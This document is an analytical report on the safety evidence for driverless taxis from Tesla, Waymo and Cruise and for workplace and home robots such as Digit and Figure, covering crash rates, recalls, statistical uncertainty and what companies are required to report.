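Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record, and much of the public analysis comes from committed critics or supporters. Both groups use the crash reports that Tesla files with NHTSA, but they count and describe the crashes differently.

At first every Tesla robotaxi carried a safety monitor, and TechSpot reported four crashes in roughly the first 250,000 miles. Tesla began running cars without monitors on 22 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) put the total at 14 by mid-February, and Asianet Newsable put it at 17 by mid-May. The fullest later tally, in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by Motorhead (2026), a critic, lists 43 crashes up to the end of September, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. The crashes without a monitor all happened from May onwards, with three a month until July,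 nine in August and six in September.

Motorhead puts the driverless mileage at nearly two million. With 24 crashes, that is about 12 crashes per million miles, with an interval of about 8 to 18 that accounts only for chance. The real uncertainty is wider because Tesla doesn't regularly publish mileage by city. The 10 million "autonomous miles" that Tesla announced in December can't be used instead, because they cover a later period and may include supervised driving.

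The figure of 12 includes every reported incident, however minor and whoever caused it, so it cannot be compared with Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles or the IIHS study's 1.28 and 4.06 police-reportable crashes. Critics often compare raw counts with human rates anyway. For example, Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counts nine crashes between July and November 2025, including one in which a car hit an animal.

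To compare Tesla's crash rate with the human rate, someone would have to identify which of its crashes were police-reportable, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo. Only 17% of Waymo's driverless incidents were. If the same were true of Tesla's, its rate would be about 2 per million miles, half the human figure. But nearly all of Tesla's reports date from after NHTSA raised the reporting threshold, so a larger share of them are probably police-reportable. If half were, Tesla's rate would be 6 per million miles, which is higher than the human figure.

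The closest like-for-like comparison is with Waymo's raw count, which was 7.4 crashes per million miles across its cities from 2021 to 2024, under the broader reporting rule. The insurance-pricing study described earlier put Waymo's rate in Austin, where Tesla's service began, at about 10, using estimated mileage. Tesla's observed rate was 12, but given chance variation, its underlying rate could be higher or lower than Waymo's in Austin.

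Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison, but there are very few of them. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that injured someone, who went to hospital. If that is the only one, Tesla's rate is about 0.5 per million miles, with an interval from 0.01 to 2.8. Waymo's rate in Austin is 0.52, and its benchmark for human drivers there is 3.25. The injury record therefore does not support the claim that Tesla's driverless cars are less safe than human drivers, though a second, unreported injury crash would double Tesla's rate. The record is also far too short to show that Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's.

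A favourable reading has the same weakness. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) found only two incidents between mid-June and mid-July 2026, both with human drivers hitting a stopped or parked Tesla. The robotaxis' two million miles over eight months average 250,000 a month. Human drivers would be in about one police-reported crash over that distance, and another driver would often be to blame, so a month without causing one is unremarkable.

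### Remote driving and the Cybercab

Until spring 2026, Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes from the public, citing confidential business information, so nobody outside the company and NHTSA could tell a serious crash from a scrape. The accounts of all of the first 17 crashes have since been published, according to Samaa TV, and they show that a remote driver was in control during one crash, which the crash counts alone had not revealed. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin stopped and would not move. The safety monitor asked for help, and a remote driver took control, steered left, drove onto the kerb and hit a metal fence.

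Motorhead counts five Tesla crashes that happened while a remote driver was in control, three of them since January 2026. In four, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the remote driver took over. Tesla reported all five with its automated system "verified engaged", and in two it didn't record a remote operator in the field for that information. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company.

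These five crashes should count in any measure of the service's safety, because passengers and people nearby face the same danger whoever is steering. They reveal little about how well the software drives, except that it got stuck. They also do not show how risky remote driving is. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that went well would not have produced a crash report. Estimating that risk would require the total number of takeovers, which Tesla would have to publish.

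The Cybercab has the shortest record. Tesla began its commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of cars, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By mid-November NHTSA had received reports of eight crashes. Loynds, citing Electrek's analysis, says four involved driverless cars in Austin and four involved supervised test cars with steering wheels and pedals. The low-speed incidents included a car hitting a pothole at 5 miles an hour and a car crossing a pavement and dropping off the kerb at 3 miles an hour. In another crash, a driver ran into the back of a driverless Cybercab. The fastest crash was at 53 miles an hour, and its injury field was marked "unknown".

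Accounts of the injuries conflict. Loynds describes a crash in Austin at 5 miles an hour that caused a minor injury and a hospital visit. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* attributes both reported injuries to faster tests with a driver aboard, and says none of the driverless crashes happened above about 5 miles an hour. The eight crashes can't be converted to a rate without separate mileage for the Cybercab. The supervised tests would need a separate rate, since a person was there to prevent crashes.

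### Why supervised driving is different

Tesla also publishes safety figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the level 2 system in its customers' cars. According to Motorhead, Tesla promotes it as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Those figures come from far more driving than the robotaxis have done, but they measure the software and an attentive owner together. Roughly,

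crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to correct

Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 in 100. The car crashes once every million miles, but without the driver it would crash every 10,000. Software that made an error every 100,000 miles, with a driver who caught only nine in ten, would have the same supervised crash rate but be ten times safer without a driver. The supervised crash rate alone cannot distinguish the two systems. Drivers may also pay less attention as the software improves, because people find it hard to keep watching a system when they rarely have to intervene. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also describes this problem.

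Owners also choose when to use the system. They may switch it off in heavy rain or near a confusing junction, which leaves the hardest miles out of its record. Motorhead reports that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's safety reports within a year. City streets have more junctions and pedestrians than highways, so a change in the overall crash rate could come from the change in roads rather than the software. Airbag crashes off the highway rose 186% from a year earlier to 414 in the first nine months of 2026, but that increase reflects growth in use as well as any change in safety.

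The data may also miss some of the worst crashes. A letter from Senator Markey's office points out that Tesla's automatic reporting depends on the car's communication system. If a crash destroys that system, the car may send no report.

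## Investigations and recalls of driverless taxis

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars hit nobody, so these incidents don't count towards any crash rate. Investigators study such events individually to find out what caused them, under what conditions they happen and whether the company's fix worked.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles most investigations and recalls of driverless taxis. It can open an inquiry after a single news report and require the company to hand over data. If the company or the agency concludes that a fault endangers safety, the company must file a recall. Waymo owns its taxis and usually repairs them with a software update, which it has sometimes finished before filing the recall. If similar incidents continue, NHTSA can open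 a "recall query" to examine whether the repair was good enough.

### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo detected the event through its monitoring, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). News reports of an incident in Atlanta that day, perhaps the same one, led NHTSA to open an inquiry in October.

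Waymo traced the fault to the software it had released on 20 August. Its cars already had a feature to make way for priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Afterwards, a car waiting for a stopped bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Waymo says the sensors were working throughout. The car had responded to the bus, but its software then wrongly put making way for the bus ahead of waiting for it.

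Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by late November. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* describes one in which a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district's count can be higher because its bus cameras record violations whether or not the police act on them.

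Waymo installed a corrected version of its software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Austin's school district still wanted the taxis off the road while children travelled to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 2 December, Waymo decided to file a recall covering 3,067 cars.

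Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of the 19 violations came after a reassuring letter from Waymo on 5 November. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain the violations that the district says continued after the December recall. Education Week (2026) reports that by 23 January 2026 the district's count had reached 23 and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, had opened its own inquiry.

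On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. For example, if NHTSA had identified 100 incidents, 40 in those two months and 60 in the nine or so school months that followed, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to about 7, even as the fleet grew. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because the totals are marked confidential in NHTSA's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

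Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. In the autumn of 2025, it had received about seven a month because of the fault. At that rate, it would have received about 28 in April, May, September and October 2026, so receiving none would be strong evidence of improvement if police and school districts were still looking for violations as closely. But the reply also suggests that citations continued for up to four months after the update. If so, the improvement probably came from later changes.

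### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and in June recalled 3,871 cars. These details come from the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

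Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone. The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before these closures exposed it. The repair improved recognition, gave higher priority to avoiding construction zones and slowed any car that might be inside one. Waymo also let its remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

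The failure had recurred by October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, cited three cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Long Beach Post, 2026) dates those entries to 5 November, so they may be among the eight, or one of the dates may be wrong. The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic on another freeway.

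The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's response that the Highway 101 entries caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other three freeway markets.

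The incident dates alone don't show whether the June repair worked. Waymo listed 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These rates are similar, but both periods begin with a known burst of incidents, and the cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn. If the 11 were the only incidents after freeway driving resumed, they were spread over 138 days. Measuring the repair's effect would require knowing how many closures the cars met and how many they entered.

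The incidents also came in groups. On 18 May, seven cars made the same kind of mistake. Human drivers make mistakes independently, but driverless taxis run the same software, so a road closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. A fleet therefore needs a way to warn or stop the other cars after the first mistake. Identical home robots would need the same protection, for example in case one mistook a sleeping baby for a pile of bedding.

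### The November recalls and the vehicle counts

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the repair. The other covers police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November.

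Published counts of the cars affected by the November recalls differ. Rivers gives 4,488, as does Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Another news report, listed by The Machine Record, gives 3,871. That is the same as the June total, so the report probably repeated the older number.

| Recall | Filed | Cars | Generation of Waymo's system |
|---|---|---|---|
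| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth |
| Police directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth |

The totals vary mostly because the fleet grew and the recalls covered different systems. A recall normally includes every car with the faulty software, even if only a dozen have shown the fault, so the totals don't measure how many cars malfunctioned.

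At the start of December 2026, Waymo's cars were off all freeways, and the company had not finished fixing how they handle closed lanes. California's restriction stays in force until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. NHTSA's school-bus query was also open, and the agency had not decided whether the 2025 repair was adequate.

### A struck child, a power cut and a petition

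On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car while other children were arriving at school. It was the only incident listed when NHTSA opened its inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), five days later. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. An impact at 14 miles an hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6.

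Waymo's comparison concerns how quickly the car braked. NHTSA is also asking whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the school and the time of day. A careful driver might have passed the double-parked cars at 10 miles an hour and stopped in time. Waymo's model can't test that possibility if it starts the human driver at 17 miles an hour. One collision also can't show how often the cars drive too fast past schools, or whether any later change made them slower.

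During San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city and Waymo taxis stopped in the road, some of them at junctions. Waymo said its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for help at once that the remote assistance service was slow to reply and traffic backed up.

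Each car was being cautious when it asked for help, but together the cars blocked streets that fire engines might have needed. Waymo promised an update that would tell its cars about large power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Testing this update would require a whole fleet to ask for help at once, or to lose remote assistance altogether. A few successful crossings of dark junctions wouldn't be enough. A company with thousands of home robots faces a similar problem if its operators can handle a normal day's requests but not the surge when a network failure makes every robot ask for help at once.

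The case against Tesla is still only an allegation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, with links to three videos, asking the agency to investigate Tesla robotaxis for speeding in school zones. On 9 October NHTSA began evaluating whether to grant the petition, which concerns an estimated 1,000 cars. The agency lists no crashes or injuries. Even if the videos are genuine, they can't show how often the cars speed there.

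### Cruise and incomplete disclosure

Investigators depend heavily on the company for video, sensor records and an honest account. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, failed to give a full account of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped, but its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

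Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began briefing officials. A law firm hired to investigate found that the staff had tried to show the full video, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the end. It also found that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly for misrepresenting the safety of its cars.

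In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. Engineers could test that repair, but Cruise had left details of a crash out of its account to regulators. This cast doubt on its crash counts, its safety claims and its description of the repair, because regulators had relied on Cruise for all of them. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had run enough driverless cars to show whether the repair worked.

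### Low injury rates and repeated dangerous behaviour

Waymo can have a low injury rate despite the school-bus violations because the rate averages over all of its driving. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 182 injury crashes over 271 million miles. If a car hit and injured a child getting off a bus, that crash would raise the rate by about half of one per cent, too little to notice. The published rate also leaves out freeways, where the road crews were working.

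Nor does the absence of collisions show that the behaviour is nearly harmless. Austin's 23 violations and Atlanta's six make 29. If none of the 29 led to a collision, the zero-failure calculation gives

1 − 0.05^(1/29) ≈ 0.098

From 29 passes, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of hitting a child on each pass is below about 10%. The true figure is probably far lower, since most children aren't in front of the car and its brakes still work. But that conclusion relies on knowing how the car behaves, and that many passes are too few to establish it.

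Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall, but the filing contains no figures for either human drivers or Waymo's cars. It seems reasonable to hold Waymo to a higher standard even if its cars pass stopped buses less often than people do, because the company can repair thousands of cars at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

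A regulator can act on both kinds of evidence. Taking Waymo's cars off city streets would probably put more people in human-driven cars, which crash and injure people more often. A regulator can keep Waymo's cars away from freeway construction without losing that safety benefit on city streets. California's restriction takes roughly this approach, barring the cars from freeways but letting the rest of the service continue. A home-robot maker could likewise stop its robots from carrying hot pans after several near misses but still let them fold laundry.

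### Do Waymo's recalls show that its monitoring works?

Waymo describes its recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in 2025 that high standards mean recognising when the cars' behaviour should be better. There is good evidence for this view. Waymo found the first known school-bus event through its monitoring, its engineers identified the cause within weeks, and in May 2026 it restricted freeway driving a day after the Bay Area incidents. A company that never filed recalls might be failing to look for problems.

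In June 2026, the safety engineer Koopman drew the opposite conclusion in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He argued that Waymo had kept operating after quick fixes for school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, and that more incidents followed each time. All three recalls came after prominent news stories, although Koopman acknowledges that this doesn't prove the stories caused them. He asked what had changed in Waymo's testing to make the next quick fix more likely to work, a question the October freeway incidents make more pressing.

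Waymo's Phoenix cars missed signs at planned closures, while its Bay Area cars drove between cones. These could be different faults, so April's fix may have done what its engineers intended. The difference would matter to an engineer looking for the cause, but a road worker is in the same danger whichever mistake brings a car into the closed lane. Testers should therefore count every entry into a closed lane when they judge whether construction zones have become safer.

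Waymo's claim about its monitoring is easy to test with bus cameras. A school district could give NHTSA every violation the cameras recorded, and NHTSA could check how many Waymo had logged before hearing from the district. If Waymo had logged 24 of 25 violations, its monitoring would look very good, but if it had logged only 10, it would have missed more than half. NHTSA could make the same comparison for freeways, using highway cameras and reports from road crews.

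Checking whether a repair has held requires counting encounters as well as violations. Suppose that before an update the cars illegally passed one in every 500 stopped buses. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 5,000, the fleet would need about 15,000 encounters without a violation. If 3,000 cars each met two stopped buses a week, this would take two and a half weeks.

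Those encounters would still involve real children and road workers, so Waymo should first test the repair on closed roads and in simulation, including in situations its engineers didn't use when designing the fix. It should also state in advance how many violations would make it withdraw the update or stop driving in those conditions. For each later violation, NHTSA would need to know which software version the car was running and whether Waymo or an outsider reported the violation first. Publishing the numbers of encounters and violations would let outsiders check the result.

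## Records from humanoid and mobile robots in workplaces and homes

Waymo publishes the number of miles its cars drive, so outsiders can calculate their crash rate. Makers of humanoid robots have published totals of hours worked, boxes moved and car parts handled, but the best-known totals come without a count of injuries or of the hours a robot spent within reach of a person.

### How many robots, and how close to people

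Estimates of how many humanoids are at work are rough. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025. He thought that only a few thousand were working and that customers had bought most of the rest for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Helen Fang of the bank HSBC estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand, and exhibitions and demonstrations for a fifth.

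In factories and warehouses, humanoids have usually worked apart from people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that every version of Agility's Digit before the newest had to stay behind physical barriers. Shelton (2026), an Agility co-founder, told a US Senate subcommittee in March that Digit handled materials "alongside human coworkers". Barriers were still required then, so the phrase presumably meant that Digit and people worked in the same building.

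Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers and to stop or sit down when someone comes too close. Agility had built about ten by November, and customers get early access in the first half of 2027. Nearly all of Digit's record therefore comes from robots that people could not easily reach. The public probably gets closest to humanoids at shows and exhibitions, where nobody has much reason to keep a log.

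### Digit in warehouses and factories

Digit, made by Agility Robotics, has the longest commercial record of any humanoid. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, it lifts plastic boxes called totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. Agility's *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reports the total, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) attributes the same figure to GXO. The customer's confirmation makes this better evidence than the maker's announcement alone.

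Neither company has said how many robots moved the totes or how long they took. Agility's investor slides from October list three robots at GXO. The commercial agreement began in June 2024, so by late October 2026 the site had been open for roughly 600 weekdays. If three robots had worked every weekday, 100,000 totes would come to about 56 per robot per day, which a person could move in an hour or two. The real pace may have been much higher, because "more than 100,000" is a minimum and the robots may have worked far fewer days.

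Agility also reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task". If that means 98 totes in 100 ended up in the right place, around 2,000 of the 100,000 did not. Some may have landed slightly crooked on the conveyor, and others may have fallen off it. Digit 4 can carry about 35 pounds, so a falling tote could injure someone below. "While on-task" may also exclude the times when the robot had stopped and was waiting for help.

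Agility's largest number is 65,000 hours of operation, which news reports connect with nine customer sites. Crowe (2026) writes in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that Agility has deployed Digit at all nine. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* instead quotes the company's phrase "deployment commitments across nine customer facilities", which could include sites that had not yet received robots. The number of robots is also unclear. Agility's slides list eight at the parts maker Schaeffler's American plants, but Schaeffler said in July that it had three. Toyota's Canadian factory had contracted for seven and was installing three in April.

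A robot working two eight-hour shifts on weekdays runs for about 4,000 hours a year, so 65,000 hours is what 16 such robots would do in a year. Suppose that in all that time no Digit seriously hurt anyone, which Agility's claim of safe operation may imply but which it has not backed with a published count. The zero-failure calculation would then rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above

3.0/65,000 ≈ 46 per million hours

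The machinery target discussed earlier was one dangerous failure per million hours. Digit's total is about 2% of the 3 million hours needed to demonstrate it. Even that comparison overstates the evidence, because a robot behind barriers could fall every week without injuring anyone.

Digit has also passed an on-site inspection by a test laboratory that the US workplace regulator recognises. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, such inspections cover mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards and apply only to the site inspected. The inspection is useful independent evidence about one installation, but it can't be applied to a warehouse with a different layout, let alone one without barriers.

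GXO has ordered more Digits for two other warehouses, which suggests the robots are not a constant nuisance. But its chief executive said the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids, and it is also dealing with two rival makers.

### Figure's robots at BMW

In early 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, described a "fleet" of robots performing "end-to-end operations" at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to EVXL's *Figure AI's Humanoid Robots at BMW* (2025). Del Rey (2025) questioned that description in the *Fortune* article *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*. According to AutoSpies, a BMW spokesperson had confirmed that until some time in March, a single robot was practising in the body shop outside production hours. Adcock disputed the *Fortune* article and threatened legal action.

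Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, published later, summarizes the whole project. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for welding. It ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, and BMW Group gives nearly the same totals. These numbers fit the spokesperson's account quite well. Figure calls the project an 11-month deployment, but at ten hours a shift and five shifts a week, 1,250 hours is only 25 weeks. Adcock's claim in February was therefore premature, although the robot later did months of real work.

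The totals for parts and cars are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they count the same work twice. Each cycle loads three parts, so 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, or one for each of the 30,000 cars the robot "contributed to".

BMW required a cycle time of 84 seconds. A robot working at that rate without a break would load about 129 parts an hour. Figure's robot averaged 72, or 56% of that. The line may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the robot, and early shifts were probably slower. Another possible explanation is that people often had to pause the robot and correct it.

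Figure wanted its robots to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human pauses or resets in a shift. Assembly Magazine points out that the company shared no data on how well the robots met these targets. Figure writes that it logged every intervention, so it should be able to give a total for the roughly 125 shifts. It calls hardware failures "minimal" without giving a number, and the only one it describes in detail is in the forearm, the part that broke most often.

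BMW concluded that humanoids can do this work safely. The Next Web (2026) reports that the project's revised safety measures included additional barriers, so the conclusion is reasonable for a robot kept apart from staff but doesn't extend to one that shares the floor with them. If there were no serious injuries in the 1,250 hours, that would rule out only serious injury rates above about one in 417 hours.

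Figure's newer robot arrived at Spartanburg in 2026 to sort parts into trolleys. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, describes soft components meant to make the robot safer, and Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls the work a "first demonstration". Neither announcement reports operating hours, failures or interventions, though there may have been little to report at that stage.

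The record from a Chinese factory trial of PIABOT's G2 robot is better in one respect, because it includes the number of attempts, the errors and the time. According to Nexithon Technologies, the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, so its true error rate under those conditions was probably below one in 760. An eight-hour trial doesn't show how the robot performs in its third month, but Figure and Agility could easily publish their own results in this form.

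### Robots in homes and in Physical Intelligence's partner businesses

1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025. NEO has a soft body and moves slowly (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*), both of which should make a collision milder. By 2026 the company had a factory in Hayward, California, but it was sending the robots to internal testing, including its own home trials, before delivering any to customers (The Next Web, *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*). The target for the first private deliveries is the end of 2026 (heise online, *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*). Orders for NEO therefore far exceed its use in customers' homes.

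Remote operation makes even a future safety record for 1X's NEO hard to interpret. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that people will partly control the first robots remotely. In October 2026 the Russian magazine Computerra still described NEO as controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. Neither source gives the share of hours or chores that the operator handles. If NEO spent 1,000 hours in homes without hurting anyone and an operator controlled it for 900 of them, a buyer would have only 100 hours of evidence about the software.

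Physical Intelligence's partners Ultra and Weave have published figures that roughly separate human help from the robots' own work. Ultra reported 96.4% autonomy over a shift of order packing. If that percentage refers to time and the shift lasted eight hours, people helped for about 17 minutes. That could be one long repair or 50 brief interventions, and a supervisor who has to step in 50 times can't safely oversee ten other robots. Ultra's figure and Weave's laundry counts don't show how close bystanders came to the robots or whether an arm ever touched anyone.

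### Older mobile robots

Warehouse vehicles have a far longer history. Shelton told the Senate that Amazon had deployed more than a million robots in the 13 years after it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012. Most of the early ones carried shelves in areas closed to ordinary staff, so collisions with people were unlikely to be the main danger.

In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a study of Amazon warehouses, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that severe injuries were about 40% lower in warehouses with robots, while milder injuries were 77% higher. A likely explanation is that the robots took over much of the walking and heavy lifting and left people standing at one station, repeating the same movements faster. When GAO, the congressional auditor, studied injuries in online-shopping warehouses, it examined a related concern that technology combined with performance targets might raise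 the risk. A humanoid such as Digit could harm workers in this way without touching them. If it feeds a conveyor faster, the person at the other end may have to pack faster, and a log of the robot's collisions would not include the sore shoulder that could result.

Pavement delivery robots work in conditions closer to those humanoids will face, because they move among strangers who never agreed to share space with them. Starship Technologies, whose six-wheeled robots deliver food in towns and on campuses, had reported more than 9 million deliveries by late 2025. That is a large amount of exposure, but calculating an injury rate also requires a count of injuries over the same deliveries. The robots' shape also limits the comparison with humanoids. A knee-high robot at walking pace can knock someone over but can't topple onto them, and Claims Journal notes that legged robots are less predictable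 and riskier near people than similar wheeled ones.

### An injury, a video and a lawsuit

Reports of robots hurting or nearly hurting people vary widely in what they establish. In September 2024, a Starship robot knocked down and injured an employee at Arizona State University, according to a campus police report. Because the report is an official record made soon afterwards, it is good evidence that the injury happened, but it can't show whether such injuries occur once in 10,000 deliveries or once in 5 million.

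A video that spread in May 2025 shows a Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid, thrashing its arms and legs while hanging from a small crane with two people beside it. The clip is fairly convincing evidence that the robot can move violently when nobody wants it to, but engineers would need its logs to tell whether the cause was a software fault, a bad command or a mistake in how the people had hung it up. Security researchers have also published flaws in Unitree robots that could let an outsider take control. Sárosi found that studies of humanoid safety cover cybersecurity less often than physical harm.

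The most serious claims about a humanoid maker are allegations in a lawsuit against Figure, filed in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 by Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could*, reports his claim that he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to break a person's skull. He says Figure dismissed him in September, days after his most direct written complaints, according to Newsio's repost of CNBC's report. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) adds his allegation that the company rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to reach the market quickly. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

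Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. No court is known to have ruled on them. Gruendel's job put him in a position to learn of such dangers, but he is also seeking damages, and Figure has an interest in denying his claim.

A verdict might not settle the safety question, because a jury could find that Figure fired him lawfully or unlawfully whether or not he was right about the robot. A laboratory can use a force sensor to measure whether the arm can break a skull, and Figure could publish the measurements whatever happens in court.

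### What employers and makers must report

American employers must log work injuries that need more than first aid, so if a Digit robot broke a worker's arm, the injury should appear in the employer's log. Employers must also tell OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, about a death within eight hours and about an amputation or hospital admission within 24. Warehouse inspectors review injury records for the current year and the previous three, according to ASSP's *OSHA renews its focus on warehousing and distribution*.

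These logs can produce proper rates. A record that OSHA holds for Ford's Chicago Stamping Plant lists 115 injuries and illnesses in 2,082,753 hours of work in 2011. The usual rate is per 200,000 hours, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year:

115 × 200,000 / 2,082,753 ≈ 11.0

But the total covers the hours that employees worked, so nobody could use it to calculate injuries per robot-hour, whether a plant had two robots or 200.

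OSHA's rules don't apply to a family at home. A home robot's maker must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Like the employer's log, these reports don't have to include robot hours, near misses or the times a remote operator took over. If NEO's hand closed an inch from a toddler's face and the operator pulled it back, the maker might have to report a defect that caused the movement, but nobody would have to keep a count of such events.

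Driverless-taxi companies face stricter rules. They must send NHTSA individual crash reports that include whether a remote operator was involved. NHTSA's order doesn't require them to report mileage, though Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Applying the same rules to robots would reveal more accidents, but outsiders still might not be able to tell how common they are.

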